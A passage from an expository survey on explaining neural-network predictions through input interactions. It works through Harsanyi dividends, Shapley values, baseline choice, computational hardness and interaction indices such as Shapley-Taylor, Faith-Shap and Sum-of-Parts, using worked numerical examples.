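# Interactions between input variables in neural networks, and what explaining them costs in guarantees

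## How a network's output divides into the effects of sets of inputs

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the model's output among its inputs. An attribution method might give a number to each patch of a photograph that a neural network classifies as a face, or to the age, occupation and other details of a credit applicant whom a network scores. Much of the mathematics comes from economics, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 what a player can reasonably expect to gain from a game that people win by cooperating.

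Giving each part of an input a single number is a problem when parts affect the output jointly. For example, a network may raise its score for "face" only when an eye, a nose and a mouth are all visible, so the increase can't be attributed to any single patch. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) describes such a feature interaction as a dependence on context between features that affect a prediction together. The Harsanyi dividend, from game theory, accounts for these joint effects exactly, and the Shapley value summarizes the dividends. A sample with n inputs has 2^n subsets, so methods that explain networks through interactions usually limit the size of the interactions, accept a weaker guarantee, or require a long computation.

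### Masking and the value function

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a rule v that gives the amount each group S of players can earn without the others. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) treat a network as such a game, with the input variables as the players and the network's score as their earnings. The researcher chooses what counts as one input, such as a pixel, a patch, a word or a column of a table. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) worked with three-dimensional objects of 2,500 points each and counted every labelled part, such as a motorbike's front wheel, as a single input. The output has to be a single number. For a classifier, they used the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives to that class.

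A network needs a value in every input position, so an input can't simply be left out the way a player can be left out of a game. Masking instead replaces the input with a fixed reference value, the baseline, which might be zero or the average over a dataset. For a network f, a sample x and a baseline b, the value function v(S) is the output of f when the inputs in S keep their values from x and all the others take their values from b. If N is the set of all inputs, v(N) is the ordinary output on x, and v(∅) is the output on the baseline.

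Some methods average over many values of the missing inputs instead of using one baseline. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, describe the two common ways to do this. The interventional (or marginal) value function draws the missing inputs from a data distribution without regard to the inputs in S, and averages the outputs. The conditional value function averages only over data that agree with x on the inputs in S. The two are equal when the inputs are statistically independent, but generally differ otherwise.

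### The dividend of a set

The dividend I(S) is the part of the output that appears only when every input in S is present. Its definition works upward from small sets. Start with I(∅) = v(∅). The dividend of a single input a is what a adds on its own, v(a) − v(∅). For a pair, take the output with both present and subtract everything already accounted for, which leaves v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅). In general:

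I(S) = v(S) − Σ I(L), summed over all proper subsets L of S.

Unrolling the recursion gives a formula with alternating signs:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(L), summed over all L ⊆ S.

Many papers subtract v(∅) from every output first, so that the empty set has dividend zero. The other dividends stay the same.

Moving the sum to the other side of the recursion gives the central property that v(S) equals the sum of I(L) over all L ⊆ S. This holds for every S, so the dividends reproduce the network's output on the full sample and on each of its 2^n masked versions. The signed formula has the same property. When it is summed over all subsets T of S, the signs of the terms containing a given v(L) add up to (1 − 1)^(|S|−|L|), which is zero unless L = S, so the total is v(S).

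A small case with three inputs makes this concrete. Suppose the masked outputs are those in the middle column.

| Inputs kept | v(S) | Dividend I(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 6 | 3 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 |
| b, c | 2 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 12 | 6 |

Inputs a and b produce outputs of 1 and 2 alone but 6 together, so the pair has a dividend of 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. Adding c raises the output from 6 to 12. Since c has no effect alone or with only one of the other inputs, the set of all three has a dividend of 6. The full output is therefore 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Masking c removes the last term and leaves 6, which matches the table.

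A lemma in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) accounts for the zeros. If one player contributes nothing unless a second player is present, every set that contains the first without the second has dividend zero. Here c contributes only when both a and b are present, so the sets c, ac and bc have dividend zero. Every set that includes a player who never contributes also has dividend zero.

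Dividends can also be negative. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least one of two inputs is present, and 0 otherwise. Each input has dividend 1, and the pair has dividend −1, because the second input adds nothing once the first is present. Trained networks have dividends of both signs. In the motorbike data of Ren, Gao and colleagues, the light and front wheel together usually had a positive dividend, while the front wheel, back frame and middle frame together usually had a negative one.

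### From dividends to Shapley values

A list of up to 2^n dividends is unwieldy, and the Shapley value condenses it to one score per input. Its usual definition does not mention dividends. The marginal contribution of input i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in output when i joins. The Shapley value φ(i) is a weighted average of these changes:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S that do not contain i.

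If the inputs are unmasked one at a time in a random order, the weight for each set S is the probability that exactly the members of S are unmasked before i (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The Shapley value is therefore the change in the network's output when i is unmasked, averaged over all orders.

The same picture leads to the dividends. When i joins the inputs already present, the output grows by the dividends of exactly those sets that have just become complete, meaning the sets that contain i and whose other members have all arrived. So i collects the dividend of a set T if and only if i is the last member of T to arrive. In a random order each of the |T| members is equally likely to be last, and i collects I(T) with probability 1/|T|. Averaging gives

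φ(i) = Σ I(T)/|T|, summed over all T that contain i.

In the example, a's share is its own 1, half of the pair's 3 and a third of the 6, for a total of 4.5. Input b's share is 2 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.5, and c's is 2. The long formula also gives 2 for c, because c's marginal contribution is 6 when it joins a and b, which has weight 1/3, and zero in every other case. According to Dehez, Shapley started from the equal shares and went from there to the marginal contributions. Harsanyi introduced the name "dividend" six years later.

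Why equal shares? Shapley's answer was a uniqueness proof. Sarpong and Commey list the axioms in the form now common in machine learning:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N), with v(∅) set to zero.
- Symmetry: two inputs that contribute equally to every set get equal scores.
- Null player: an input that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the separate scores.

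The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists only three axioms because its efficiency axiom also ensures that a player who never contributes gets a score of zero. That axiom requires the scores inside a set T to add up to v(T) whenever the players outside T never affect the output.

The uniqueness proof starts with games in which a group earns 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. In these games, the axioms imply that players outside T get nothing and those inside get 1/|T| each. Every game is a weighted sum of these games, with the dividends as weights, so linearity determines the payoffs in all other games. Without symmetry, other payoffs are possible, and Dehez surveys the family obtained by dividing each group's dividend among its members in some proportion. In the example, this family includes every score for c between 0 and 6, all compatible with a total of 12.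 So c's score of 2 reflects a convention of fairness as well as the network's behaviour.

### What the choice of baseline changes

These results depend on v, which the researcher chooses. Suppose the three-input network computes a + 2b + 3ab + 6abc, the sample has all three inputs equal to 1, and the baseline is zero for every input. These values reproduce the table. If the baseline of c changes from 0 to 0.5 while the network and the sample stay the same, the output with only c masked is 9 instead of 6. The dividend of the pair {a, b} rises from 3 to 6, the dividend of the triple {a, b, c} falls from 6 to 3, and the Shapley values of a, b and c become 5, 6 and 1.

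*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which changing the baselines changes every dividend and Shapley value. The function is w(p − 2)(q − 3), evaluated at p = 3 and q = 4. With baselines of 2 for p and 3 for q, the only nonzero dividend is w, for the pair, and each input has a Shapley value of 0.5w. With baselines of 1 and 1, there are four nonzero dividends: 2w for the empty set, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair. The Shapley values are then −w for p and 0 for q. Both sets of values are exact, but they divide different quantities because the network's output is compared with a baseline output of 0 in the first case and 2w in the second.

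They conclude that the best baseline is the one that gives the simplest explanation, and they prove that for a product of this form, m ill-chosen baselines can turn one dividend into as many as 2^m. They also measured how much of the original effects survived masking and how many new effects it introduced on two image datasets, where a lower score is better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, zero baselines scored 1.17, blurring 0.42, conditional masking 0.38 and mean values 0.30. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, mean values were the worst of the four at 0.80 and conditional masking the best at 0.40. Baselines learned by their own method scored 0.22 on MNIST and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, but these results are less impressive than they seem because the method is designed to find the same kind of simplicity that lowers the score. A short formula has an obvious natural baseline, but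 for a trained network, preferring the simplest explanation is itself an assumption, and Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method makes assumptions. A proof that a score is exact applies only to one network, one sample and one value function.

### Interaction is not correlation

Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. Interaction is a property of the function the network computes, whereas correlation, the tendency of two inputs' values to go together, is a property of the data. Either can occur without the other.

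The inputs to XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, interact even when they are independent fair coin flips. For the sample (1, 0), knowing one input leaves the expected output at 0.5 and knowing both raises it to 1, so the pair has a dividend of 0.5 and each input alone has a dividend of 0. Conversely, the inputs to the sum x₁ + x₂ do not interact, even when they are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal chance. For the sample (1, 1), the interventional value function correctly gives the pair a dividend of 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.

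The conditional value function gives a different answer because seeing one input reveals the other. Each input alone already brings the expected output to 2, so the pair's dividend is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1, which counts the correlation as an interaction. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) object to a similar mixing in scores of global importance, which rate a feature over a whole dataset. They split each score into the feature's contribution alone, the part due to interactions and the part due to dependencies, and prove that this split is unique.

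Fixed baselines and interventional averages keep the pair dividend of a sum at zero, but they can evaluate the network on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. If two inputs are always equal in the data, for example, the masked samples (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, and the network's output on them may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

### Why exact values are expensive

If a network can only be queried from outside, computing φ(i) exactly requires all 2^n masked outputs. Each output has a nonzero weight in the formula for φ(i), so if even one is missing, φ(i) could have any value. Twenty inputs require 1,048,576 outputs, and a hundred require about 10^30. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of full enumeration at around 20 inputs.

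A network's weights are available, however, and knowing them can let us compute a long sum without evaluating every term. In a linear model, for example, adding an input changes the output by the same amount whichever set it joins, so one subtraction replaces the whole sum. The number of terms therefore does not prove that the problem is hard, and the proof of hardness uses a different argument.

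In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues showed that when a model's inputs are independent, computing its SHAP values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing its average output. SHAP is the name Lundberg and Lee gave in 2017 to Shapley values for model predictions. The SHAP values add up to the output on the sample minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the output on the sample gives the average. Conversely, the SHAP values can be computed from average outputs. The Shapley weights depend only on the size of a set, so it is enough to know, for each size k, the sum of the expected outputs over all sets of k known inputs. For n inputs, these n + 1 sums are the coefficients of a polynomial in z, which can be evaluated by shifting every input's probabilities by an amount that depends on z and computing the average output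 again. Doing this for n + 1 values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which have a unique solution.

The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression, even if all inputs are uniformly random. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the ways to divide a list of numbers into two halves with equal sums, which is the problem the proof starts from. Counting solutions also settles whether any exist, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-hard ones. A neuron with a sigmoid activation is a logistic regression, so the hardness carries over to sigmoid networks. The hardness applies to the probability that a logistic regression assigns. Its log-odds are a linear function of the inputs, so the Shapley values of the log-odds are trivial to compute.

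Shapley values can be hard to compute exactly even when the value function uses one fixed baseline instead of an average. Marzouk and colleagues showed this using weighted voting, in which each voter has a number of votes and a group wins if its votes reach a quota. A "dummy" is a voter who never makes the difference. Deciding whether a voter is a dummy is coNP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no fast way to rule out all counterexamples is known. They construct a sigmoid network whose masked outputs closely approximate the vote's outcome. Adding a voter never makes a winning group lose, so a voter's Shapley value is zero only if the voter is a dummy, and a fast exact method for the network would also identify dummies quickly. The same argument covers recurrent networks with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative sums). This is a coNP-type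 result, unlike the #P-hardness result for averages. They also prove that for decision trees and linear regression, the baseline and interventional values take polynomial time even when a hidden Markov model generates correlated inputs, while the conditional values remain intractable in that setting.

These theorems concern the worst case in a class of networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorems do not establish whether a particular case is quick in practice. A designer can also build a network whose structure gives the sum few terms.

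### Four kinds of guarantee

Researchers use "exact" and "provable" for several different achievements, and the three-input example is enough to tell them apart.

A guarantee of exact scores is a proof that the reported numbers are the model's Shapley values, here 4.5, 5.5 and 2. Chen and colleagues obtain this guarantee by designing a network in which each internal unit represents the joint presence of a known set of inputs. Dividing each unit's contribution equally among the inputs in its set gives the scores. Proven bounds are a weaker guarantee, which gives an interval that certainly contains the true score, such as 1.9 to 2.1 for c. Boetius and colleagues compute such intervals for ordinary networks and can narrow them as far as time allows. An estimate from random sampling can be just as close to 2, but its error is not certain to stay within a given limit.

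Exact reconstruction means recovering all eight outputs in the table, whereas exact scores means computing three numbers derived from those outputs. By the identity shown above, the full set of dividends reconstructs the outputs exactly for any network. Keeping only the largest dividends makes the reconstruction approximate, and its accuracy depends on sparsity, that is, on how few dividends are far from zero.

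A set of inputs is sufficient for a decision if fixing their values guarantees that decision whatever allowed values the other inputs take, a definition that uses no scores. Suppose the three-input network approves an application when its output is at least 5, and each input can vary between 0 and 1. With a and b fixed at 1, the output is 6 + 6c, which is never below 6, so a and b are provably sufficient for approval. Fixing a and c at 1 is not sufficient, because the output drops to 1 when b is 0. Such a proof holds only for the allowed range. If c could go down to −1, the output could reach 0, and a and b would no longer be sufficient.

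## What scores of limited order leave out: Shapley values and interaction indices

In the three-input example, the Shapley values of 4.5 for a, 5.5 for b and 2 for c add up to the full output of 12, but they fail as an additive explanation, in which each input would contribute its score whenever it is present. When c is masked, the scores of a and b add up to 10, but the network's output is 6. The excess of 4 arises because masking c removes the triple's dividend from the output, while the scores of a and b each still include a share of 2 from it. For the other partly masked samples, the sum of the scores differs from the output by between 2 and 5.5.

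Other single-input scores would do no better overall than Shapley values. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, show that among all additive explanations that are exact for the empty and the full input, the Shapley values have the smallest weighted squared error on the remaining masked samples. Work on Sum-of-Parts models proves lower bounds on the error of explanations that score one input at a time.

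The scores also don't show whether the network has interactions. A network that computes 4.5a + 5.5b + 2c has none, yet its Shapley values are the same. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) adds that an input can score zero while taking part in several interactions whose effects cancel. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) measured how often inputs with similar scores behave differently. Its method compares an input's effect on its own with its effect alongside the others, then labels the input, for instance as "amplified" if the others strengthen its effect or "redundant" if they already supply the same effect. On eight tabular datasets, 45–57% of the input pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels.

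### Three indices at order 2

An interaction index of order k gives a score to every set of up to k inputs. Larger sets get no score, so the index needs a rule for their dividends. At order 2 the example has one such dividend, the triple's 6. Dropping it would leave scores of 1, 2 and 0 for the single inputs and 3, 0 and 0 for the pairs. These scores reproduce seven of the eight masked outputs, but for the full input, whose prediction needs explaining, they add up to 6 instead of 12. The three indices below all satisfy efficiency, so each must include the missing 6 in its scores.

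Each of them builds on the interaction of a set S in the presence of other inputs T:

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T ∪ L), summed over all L ⊆ S.

If T is empty, this quantity is the dividend of S. For the pair {a, b} in the example, this quantity is 3 when c is masked and 12 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 9 when c is present.

Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced the Shapley-Taylor index in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). Sets smaller than k simply receive their dividends. A set of exactly k inputs receives the average of Δ_S(T) over random orders of arrival, where T contains the inputs that arrive before any member of S:

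score(S) = (k/n) · Σ Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|), summed over all T that do not overlap S.

Here C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. Input c arrives before both a and b in a third of the orders, so the pair {a, b} scores (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·9 = 5. The same rule divides the dividend of each set larger than k equally among its subsets of size k, so each pair gets 2 of the triple's 6. The single inputs score 1, 2 and 0, and the pairs ab, ac and bc score 5, 2 and 2.

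Bordt and von Luxburg proposed n-Shapley values. The n in the name stands for the order, written as k in these formulas because n already counts the inputs. Sets of size k get their score from an older rule, the Shapley interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens, which for a pair gives equal total weight to each size of T. The pair {a, b} therefore scores (3 + 9)/2 = 6, and the other two pairs score 3 each. These pair scores already total 12, as do the Shapley values, so keeping both would count the output twice. At order 2, n-Shapley subtracts half of every pair's score from each of its members:

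score(i) = φ(i) − ½ · Σ score(ij), summed over all other inputs j.

This gives 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 for a, 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 for b and 2 − 3 = −1 for c. At higher orders, the factor −1/2 becomes a series of Bernoulli numbers (1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on). These are the coefficients that keep the total equal to the prediction.

Faith-Shap extends the fitting problem behind the Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues choose the scores of all sets up to size k so that their sums match the masked outputs as closely as possible. The fit must be exact on the empty and the full input, and each other set S has a weight proportional to

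(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

Solving this problem gives each set a score equal to its dividend plus a correction for the dividends above order k. At order 2, the correction adds half of a triple's dividend to each of its pairs and subtracts a sixth of that dividend from each of its single inputs. The example's scores are therefore 0, 1 and −1 for the single inputs and 6, 3 and 3 for the pairs, the same as for n-Shapley. The two methods agree at order 2 only up to three inputs. Faith-Shap gives each pair 3/10 of a four-input dividend and each single input −1/5, whereas n-Shapley gives 1/3 and −1/4.

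Adding up the scores of the inputs and pairs that remain after masking shows what each explanation predicts.

| Inputs kept | Network | Shapley values | Shapley-Taylor | n-Shapley and Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| a, b | 6 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| a, c | 1 | 6.5 | 3 | 2 |
| b, c | 2 | 7.5 | 4 | 3 |
| a, b, c | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

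With three inputs, Faith-Shap weights all six partly masked samples equally. Its squared errors add up to 6, compared with 12 for Shapley-Taylor and 105 for the Shapley values. The fit is better overall, but every partial output is slightly wrong. Input c scores −1 although it never lowers the network's output, either alone or with other inputs.

### Which axioms cause the disagreement

All three indices satisfy versions of linearity, symmetry, the null-player axiom and efficiency. These axioms determine the scores uniquely when only single inputs are scored, but not at order 2, when pairs are scored too. Suppose a game has value 1 if a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each input gets the same score x, and at order 1 efficiency requires 3x = 1. At order 2 each pair also gets the same score y, so the requirement becomes 3x + 3y = 1. This equation has infinitely many solutions,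 and each index adds a further requirement that selects one.

Shapley-Taylor adds the interaction distribution axiom, which requires sets smaller than k to score zero in a game that rewards only a larger set, so x = 0 and y = 1/3. The name comes from calculus because *Technical Note* (2020) describes the index as a Taylor series of the game. The sets of size k receive its remainder term.

The pair scores in n-Shapley follow from a recursive axiom, under which the interaction of a and b is a's Shapley value with b present minus its Shapley value with b absent. In the example, these values are 7 and 1, so the score is 6. Restoring efficiency then determines the single-input scores. Faith-Shap instead requires the best weighted fit, and Tsai and colleagues prove that only one index combines such a fit with the four standard axioms. For three inputs, both methods give x = −1/6 and y = 1/2.

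Tsai and colleagues consider the other two requirements less natural than their own and illustrate this with a game for 11 people. Each person adds 1 unit of output and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, but one person working alone produces nothing. They argue that sensible scores are about 1 per person and −0.1 per pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody produces anything alone, so it has to divide the total of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair then scores +0.1, which would imply that working together helps. n-Shapley gives 0.5 per person and 0 per pair.

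This game favours a method that fits all groups at once, because a formula with only single and pairwise terms describes every group except the 11 one-person groups. Shapley-Taylor, unlike Faith-Shap, gives the exact effect of an input on its own.

### When the indices recover the model

The three indices differ only in how they redistribute dividends above order k. If a model has no such dividends, all three return the dividends themselves. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that this holds for an additive model of order k, meaning a sum of functions that each depend on at most k inputs, if the value function is interventional, or if it is conditional and the inputs are statistically independent. In both cases, the indices of order k all agree, and each score depends only on the values of the inputs in its own set. For k = 1, interventional SHAP values therefore recover a model without interactions,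 even if its individual functions are strongly nonlinear.

Under the interventional value function, a model of order k has no dividends above order k, because each term of the model cancels out of the dividend of any set containing an input the term does not use. For example, a term g(x₁, x₂) contributes nothing to the dividend of inputs 1 and 3. Unmasking input 3 does not change the average of g, so the dividend's formula contains equal amounts of g with opposite signs. The result also holds for a single fixed baseline, for the same reason.

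This argument fails for the conditional value function when inputs are correlated, because that function treats correlation as interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg's counterexample again uses the sum x₁ + x₂, but with correlated normal inputs of mean zero and variance one. If the correlation is 0.5 and the sample is (0, 2), the interventional Shapley values are 0 and 2, as the formula suggests, but the conditional ones are −0.5 and 2.5. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) finds that, with Shapley-Taylor, an input that the function ignores always scores zero under the interventional value function, but not always under the conditional one.

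Recovery also has a limited meaning for models with interactions, because the dividends depend on the baseline. The scores are correct for the function whichever baseline is used, but they may not match the formula its designer had in mind.

If the model's order is higher than k, the dividends of interactions above order k are divided among the lower-order scores. Bordt and von Luxburg show this with a classifier that predicts income from ten features, using the most similar people in its training data. The Shapley values of age, plotted against age, are scattered because each one also contains shares of interactions with other features. The scatter shrinks at orders 2 and 4, and at order 10 the points follow a single curve.

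How often ordinary models exceed a low order has to be measured. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average order of the dividends in several classifiers, weighting each dividend by its absolute size. In the three-input example this average is (1·1 + 1·2 + 2·3 + 3·6)/12 = 2.25. On four tabular datasets, nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high averages, although they tended to be less accurate than additive models with no interactions. A high order therefore doesn't indicate a better model, but it does rule out recovery by a low-order index. Checking the theorem's condition for a model whose structure is unknown requires information about the dividends that a low-order index omits.

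### Scores for a group and for its members

Sharing out dividends also makes scores depend on what counts as one input. A user of a language model might score the tokens "rain" and "-ing" separately or treat "raining" as one word. In the three-input example, a and b have a combined Shapley value of 10. Merging them into one input gives a two-player game in which the merged input contributes 6 alone and 12 when it joins c. The merged input's Shapley value is 9, and c's rises from 2 to 3.

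Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, trace such conflicts to dividends of sets that include some members of the group but not all. They propose scoring a group S only from the sets that contain the whole of it:

φ(S) = Σ (|S|/|T|) · I(T), summed over all T that contain S.

Their full version adds "OR" effects, which appear when any member of a set is present. With dividends alone, {a, b} gets all of the pair's 3 and two-thirds of the triple's 6, for a total of 7. This is 3 less than 10 because it leaves out the individual dividends of a and b, which are 1 and 2.

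Ordinary efficiency no longer holds under this repair, because the group's 7 and c's 2 add up to 9 rather than 12. Zheng and colleagues restore the total by adding the leftover 3 as a separate term. The group's score therefore measures how strongly its members act as a unit rather than their total importance. In a network that computes a + 2b, the group {a, b} would score 0 even though nothing else affects the output.

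Zheng and colleagues use the same division to judge whether a group is a sensible unit. One of their measures, Q, is the share of the members' total effect that comes from sets containing the whole group, with every effect taken at its absolute value. For {a, b} it is 7/10. They tested Q on networks trained to imitate formulas with known interactions. It averaged 0.948 for groups that the formulas always used as a unit and 0.013 for groups that they always split. In a film review, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743 in the language model BERT-large. In another review, "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.425. The tests on formulas are stronger evidence because the right answer is known. Calculating Q requires the output for every possible masking of the inputs, so only ten words in each sentence could vary, and an experiment with the Go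 program KataGo covered ten stones.

### Negative interactions and undervalued inputs

When two inputs supply the same effect, their interaction is negative and each loses part of its score. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, give the example

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

where every input is 0 or 1 and the sample has them all at 1. Input 8 alone raises the output by 7 and input 4 alone by 4, yet their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. Inputs 5, 6 and 7 can each supply 6 of input 8's 7 units. The four inputs share those 6 units equally, and input 8 keeps only the last unit for itself. Saturation has the same effect. Once one large input has pushed a sigmoid close to its maximum, another can add little. Max pooling and softmax attention make such overlaps likely in neural networks.

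Chang and colleagues rewrite the Shapley value as the effect an input has alone plus a weighted sum of its pairwise interactions with other inputs in every context. Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), sets every negative interaction in this sum to zero. API gives input 8 a score of 7 and input 4 a score of 4. If a game has no negative interactions, as in the three-input example, API equals the Shapley value.

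API does not satisfy efficiency. In the example with the two maxima, its scores add up to 32, but the output is 11. It does not satisfy linearity either, because a negative interaction in one part of a network can no longer cancel a positive one in another. The Shapley values it replaces are a reasonable answer to a different question. Removing input 8 from the full sample lowers the output by only 1, while removing input 4 lowers it by 3, so input 4 is harder to replace. Chang and colleagues warn that in regression, where decreases in the output matter, discarding all negative interactions could misrepresent some inputs.

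For large networks, the interactions are estimated from gradients and random orders of inputs. On photographs, API concentrated on features such as a red panda's eyes and nose, while the estimated Shapley values were more spread out. In one negative film review classified by BERT, the highest Shapley values fell on "hardly be", while API picked out "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". API's explanations look more sensible to people, but that is weaker evidence than a test against the network's behaviour. In tests that added the top-scoring image patches or removed the lowest-scoring ones, KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, sometimes did better than API.

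A negative interaction can mean that two inputs overlap or that one blocks the other. Oh compares an OR function with both inputs on and an AND function with one input off. If the reference data are independent fair coin flips, the pair's dividend is −0.25 in both cases. In the OR case, either input is enough, so the other is redundant. In the AND case, the input that is off blocks the one that is on, so switching off the blocked input would change nothing. API still gives the blocked input a score of 0.25, twice its Shapley value. In synthetic tests, Oh's labels distinguish the two situations with about 75% accuracy, while interaction values alone fail every time. Oh's method was slightly worse than dedicated indices at finding which pairs interact.

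### The cost of computing the scores

The number of sets of up to k inputs, out of n, grows roughly as n^k/k!. At order 3, there are 1,350 scores for 20 inputs, 166,750 for 100 and about 167 million for 1,000. SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid this enumeration by searching for the few large interactions. For a general network, even a single Faith-Shap score depends on all 2^n masked outputs, but if the model is known to have low order, a polynomial number of dividends is enough.

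Sampling requires fewer model outputs but gives only approximate scores. Tsai and colleagues estimated pair scores for a BERT classifier on texts of 15 words, each of which has 32,768 masked versions. Reaching an average squared error below 0.001 took 887 model evaluations for Faith-Shap, 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. Faith-Shap needed fewer because regression can estimate all of its scores together, while the other two relied on sampling random orders.

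*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the exact calculation of Faith-Shap once all the masked outputs are available. The direct method combines each scored set S with every larger set T that contains it, which takes time proportional to n^k · 2^n. The correction for T depends only on the sizes of S and T, so *TT-FSI* goes through the inputs one at a time and keeps a running count of each size. This lets it store the calculation as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays that represents one very large array, and reduces the time to at most proportional to k² · n³ · 2^n.

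| Inputs (order 3) | TT-FSI | SHAP-IQ, exact mode | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 ms | 2.5 ms | 21.7 ms |
| 14 | 25 ms | 1,997 ms | 6,909 ms |
| 16 | 156 ms | out of memory | over 1 hour |
| 20 | 7.95 s | out of memory | over 1 hour |

At 14 inputs, TT-FSI used 21 MB of memory and SHAP-IQ, an existing software package, used 4.1 GB. That is a 195-fold reduction, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 290. Much of the gain comes from comparing TT-FSI with inefficient software. SHAP-IQ runs out of memory because, for n inputs, it builds a full table with 2^n rows and columns to hold weights that would fit in a single list. Kim and Lee also tried ordinary dynamic programming, which took 37.7 ms on a CPU with 16 inputs, about a quarter of TT-FSI's time. On a graphics processor, TT-FSI was faster, at 8.4 ms compared with 48.2 ms.

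These exact methods all still need the 2^n masked outputs, and Kim and Lee put TT-FSI's practical limit at about 25 inputs. They computed each masked output as an average over 100 background samples, so the scores are exact only for those estimated averages. Estimating the averages becomes a serious problem at high orders. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on functions that alternate between 0 and 1 like a checkerboard, where the only interaction is among all the inputs the function uses. False lower-order effects appeared when there were too few background samples. With up to a million samples, they could measure a three-input interaction precisely, but they could detect a seven-input interaction without measuring it precisely.

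## Sum-of-Parts: scoring groups of inputs instead of single inputs

An interaction index scores every set of inputs up to a small order and has to redistribute the dividends of larger sets. A model can avoid the leftovers if its prediction is a sum over a few groups of any size. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, call such a model a self-attributing neural network and define its output as

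f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) · h(x on Gᵢ), summed over the groups G₁ to Gₘ.

Each term applies a function h to one group of inputs, with the others masked, and multiplies the result by a weight θᵢ(x). This product, αᵢ, is the group's score. Several older designs fit the definition. A basic neural additive model gives each input its own group, BagNet adds up evidence from small fixed patches of an image, and FRESH predicts from a single group of words that have high attention weights in a network.

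### Insertion and deletion error

By definition, the scores add up to the output on the full sample, but they may not describe partly masked samples accurately. You and colleagues use two errors to measure how well they do. Both errors use a baseline of zero and compare the scores with a target function, whose masked outputs are v(S).

- The insertion error of a set S is |v(S) − v(∅) − Σ αᵢ|, summed over the groups that lie entirely inside S.
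- The deletion error of S is |v(N) − v(N without S) − Σ αᵢ|, summed over the groups that share at least one input with S.

Adding either error over all 2^n sets gives the total.

The smallest interesting case is the product x₁·x₂ at the sample (1, 1). With one score per input, the insertion errors are |α₁| for the first input alone, |α₂| for the second alone and |1 − α₁ − α₂| for both. The three numbers inside the bars add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to at least 1. The Shapley values of 0.5 each reach this minimum, and so do two scores of zero. A single group {1, 2} with a score of 1 has no insertion error, because its score counts only when both inputs are present. The deletion errors have the same minimum totals, 1 for separate scores and 0 for the group.

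### How the error grows with the number of inputs

Longer products do not raise the total insertion error. If every input scores zero, the only error is on the full sample, so the total stays at 1 however many inputs the product has. You et al. therefore split the inputs into three equal blocks and add two overlapping products, one over blocks 1 and 2 and the other over blocks 2 and 3.

Finding the scores with the smallest total error is a linear program, so any solution to its dual problem gives a lower bound on that error. A dual solution assigns each set S a weight between −1 and 1 such that, for every input, the weights of the sets containing it add up to zero. The scores then cancel out of the weighted sum of errors, leaving the weighted sum of the outputs v(S) as the lower bound.

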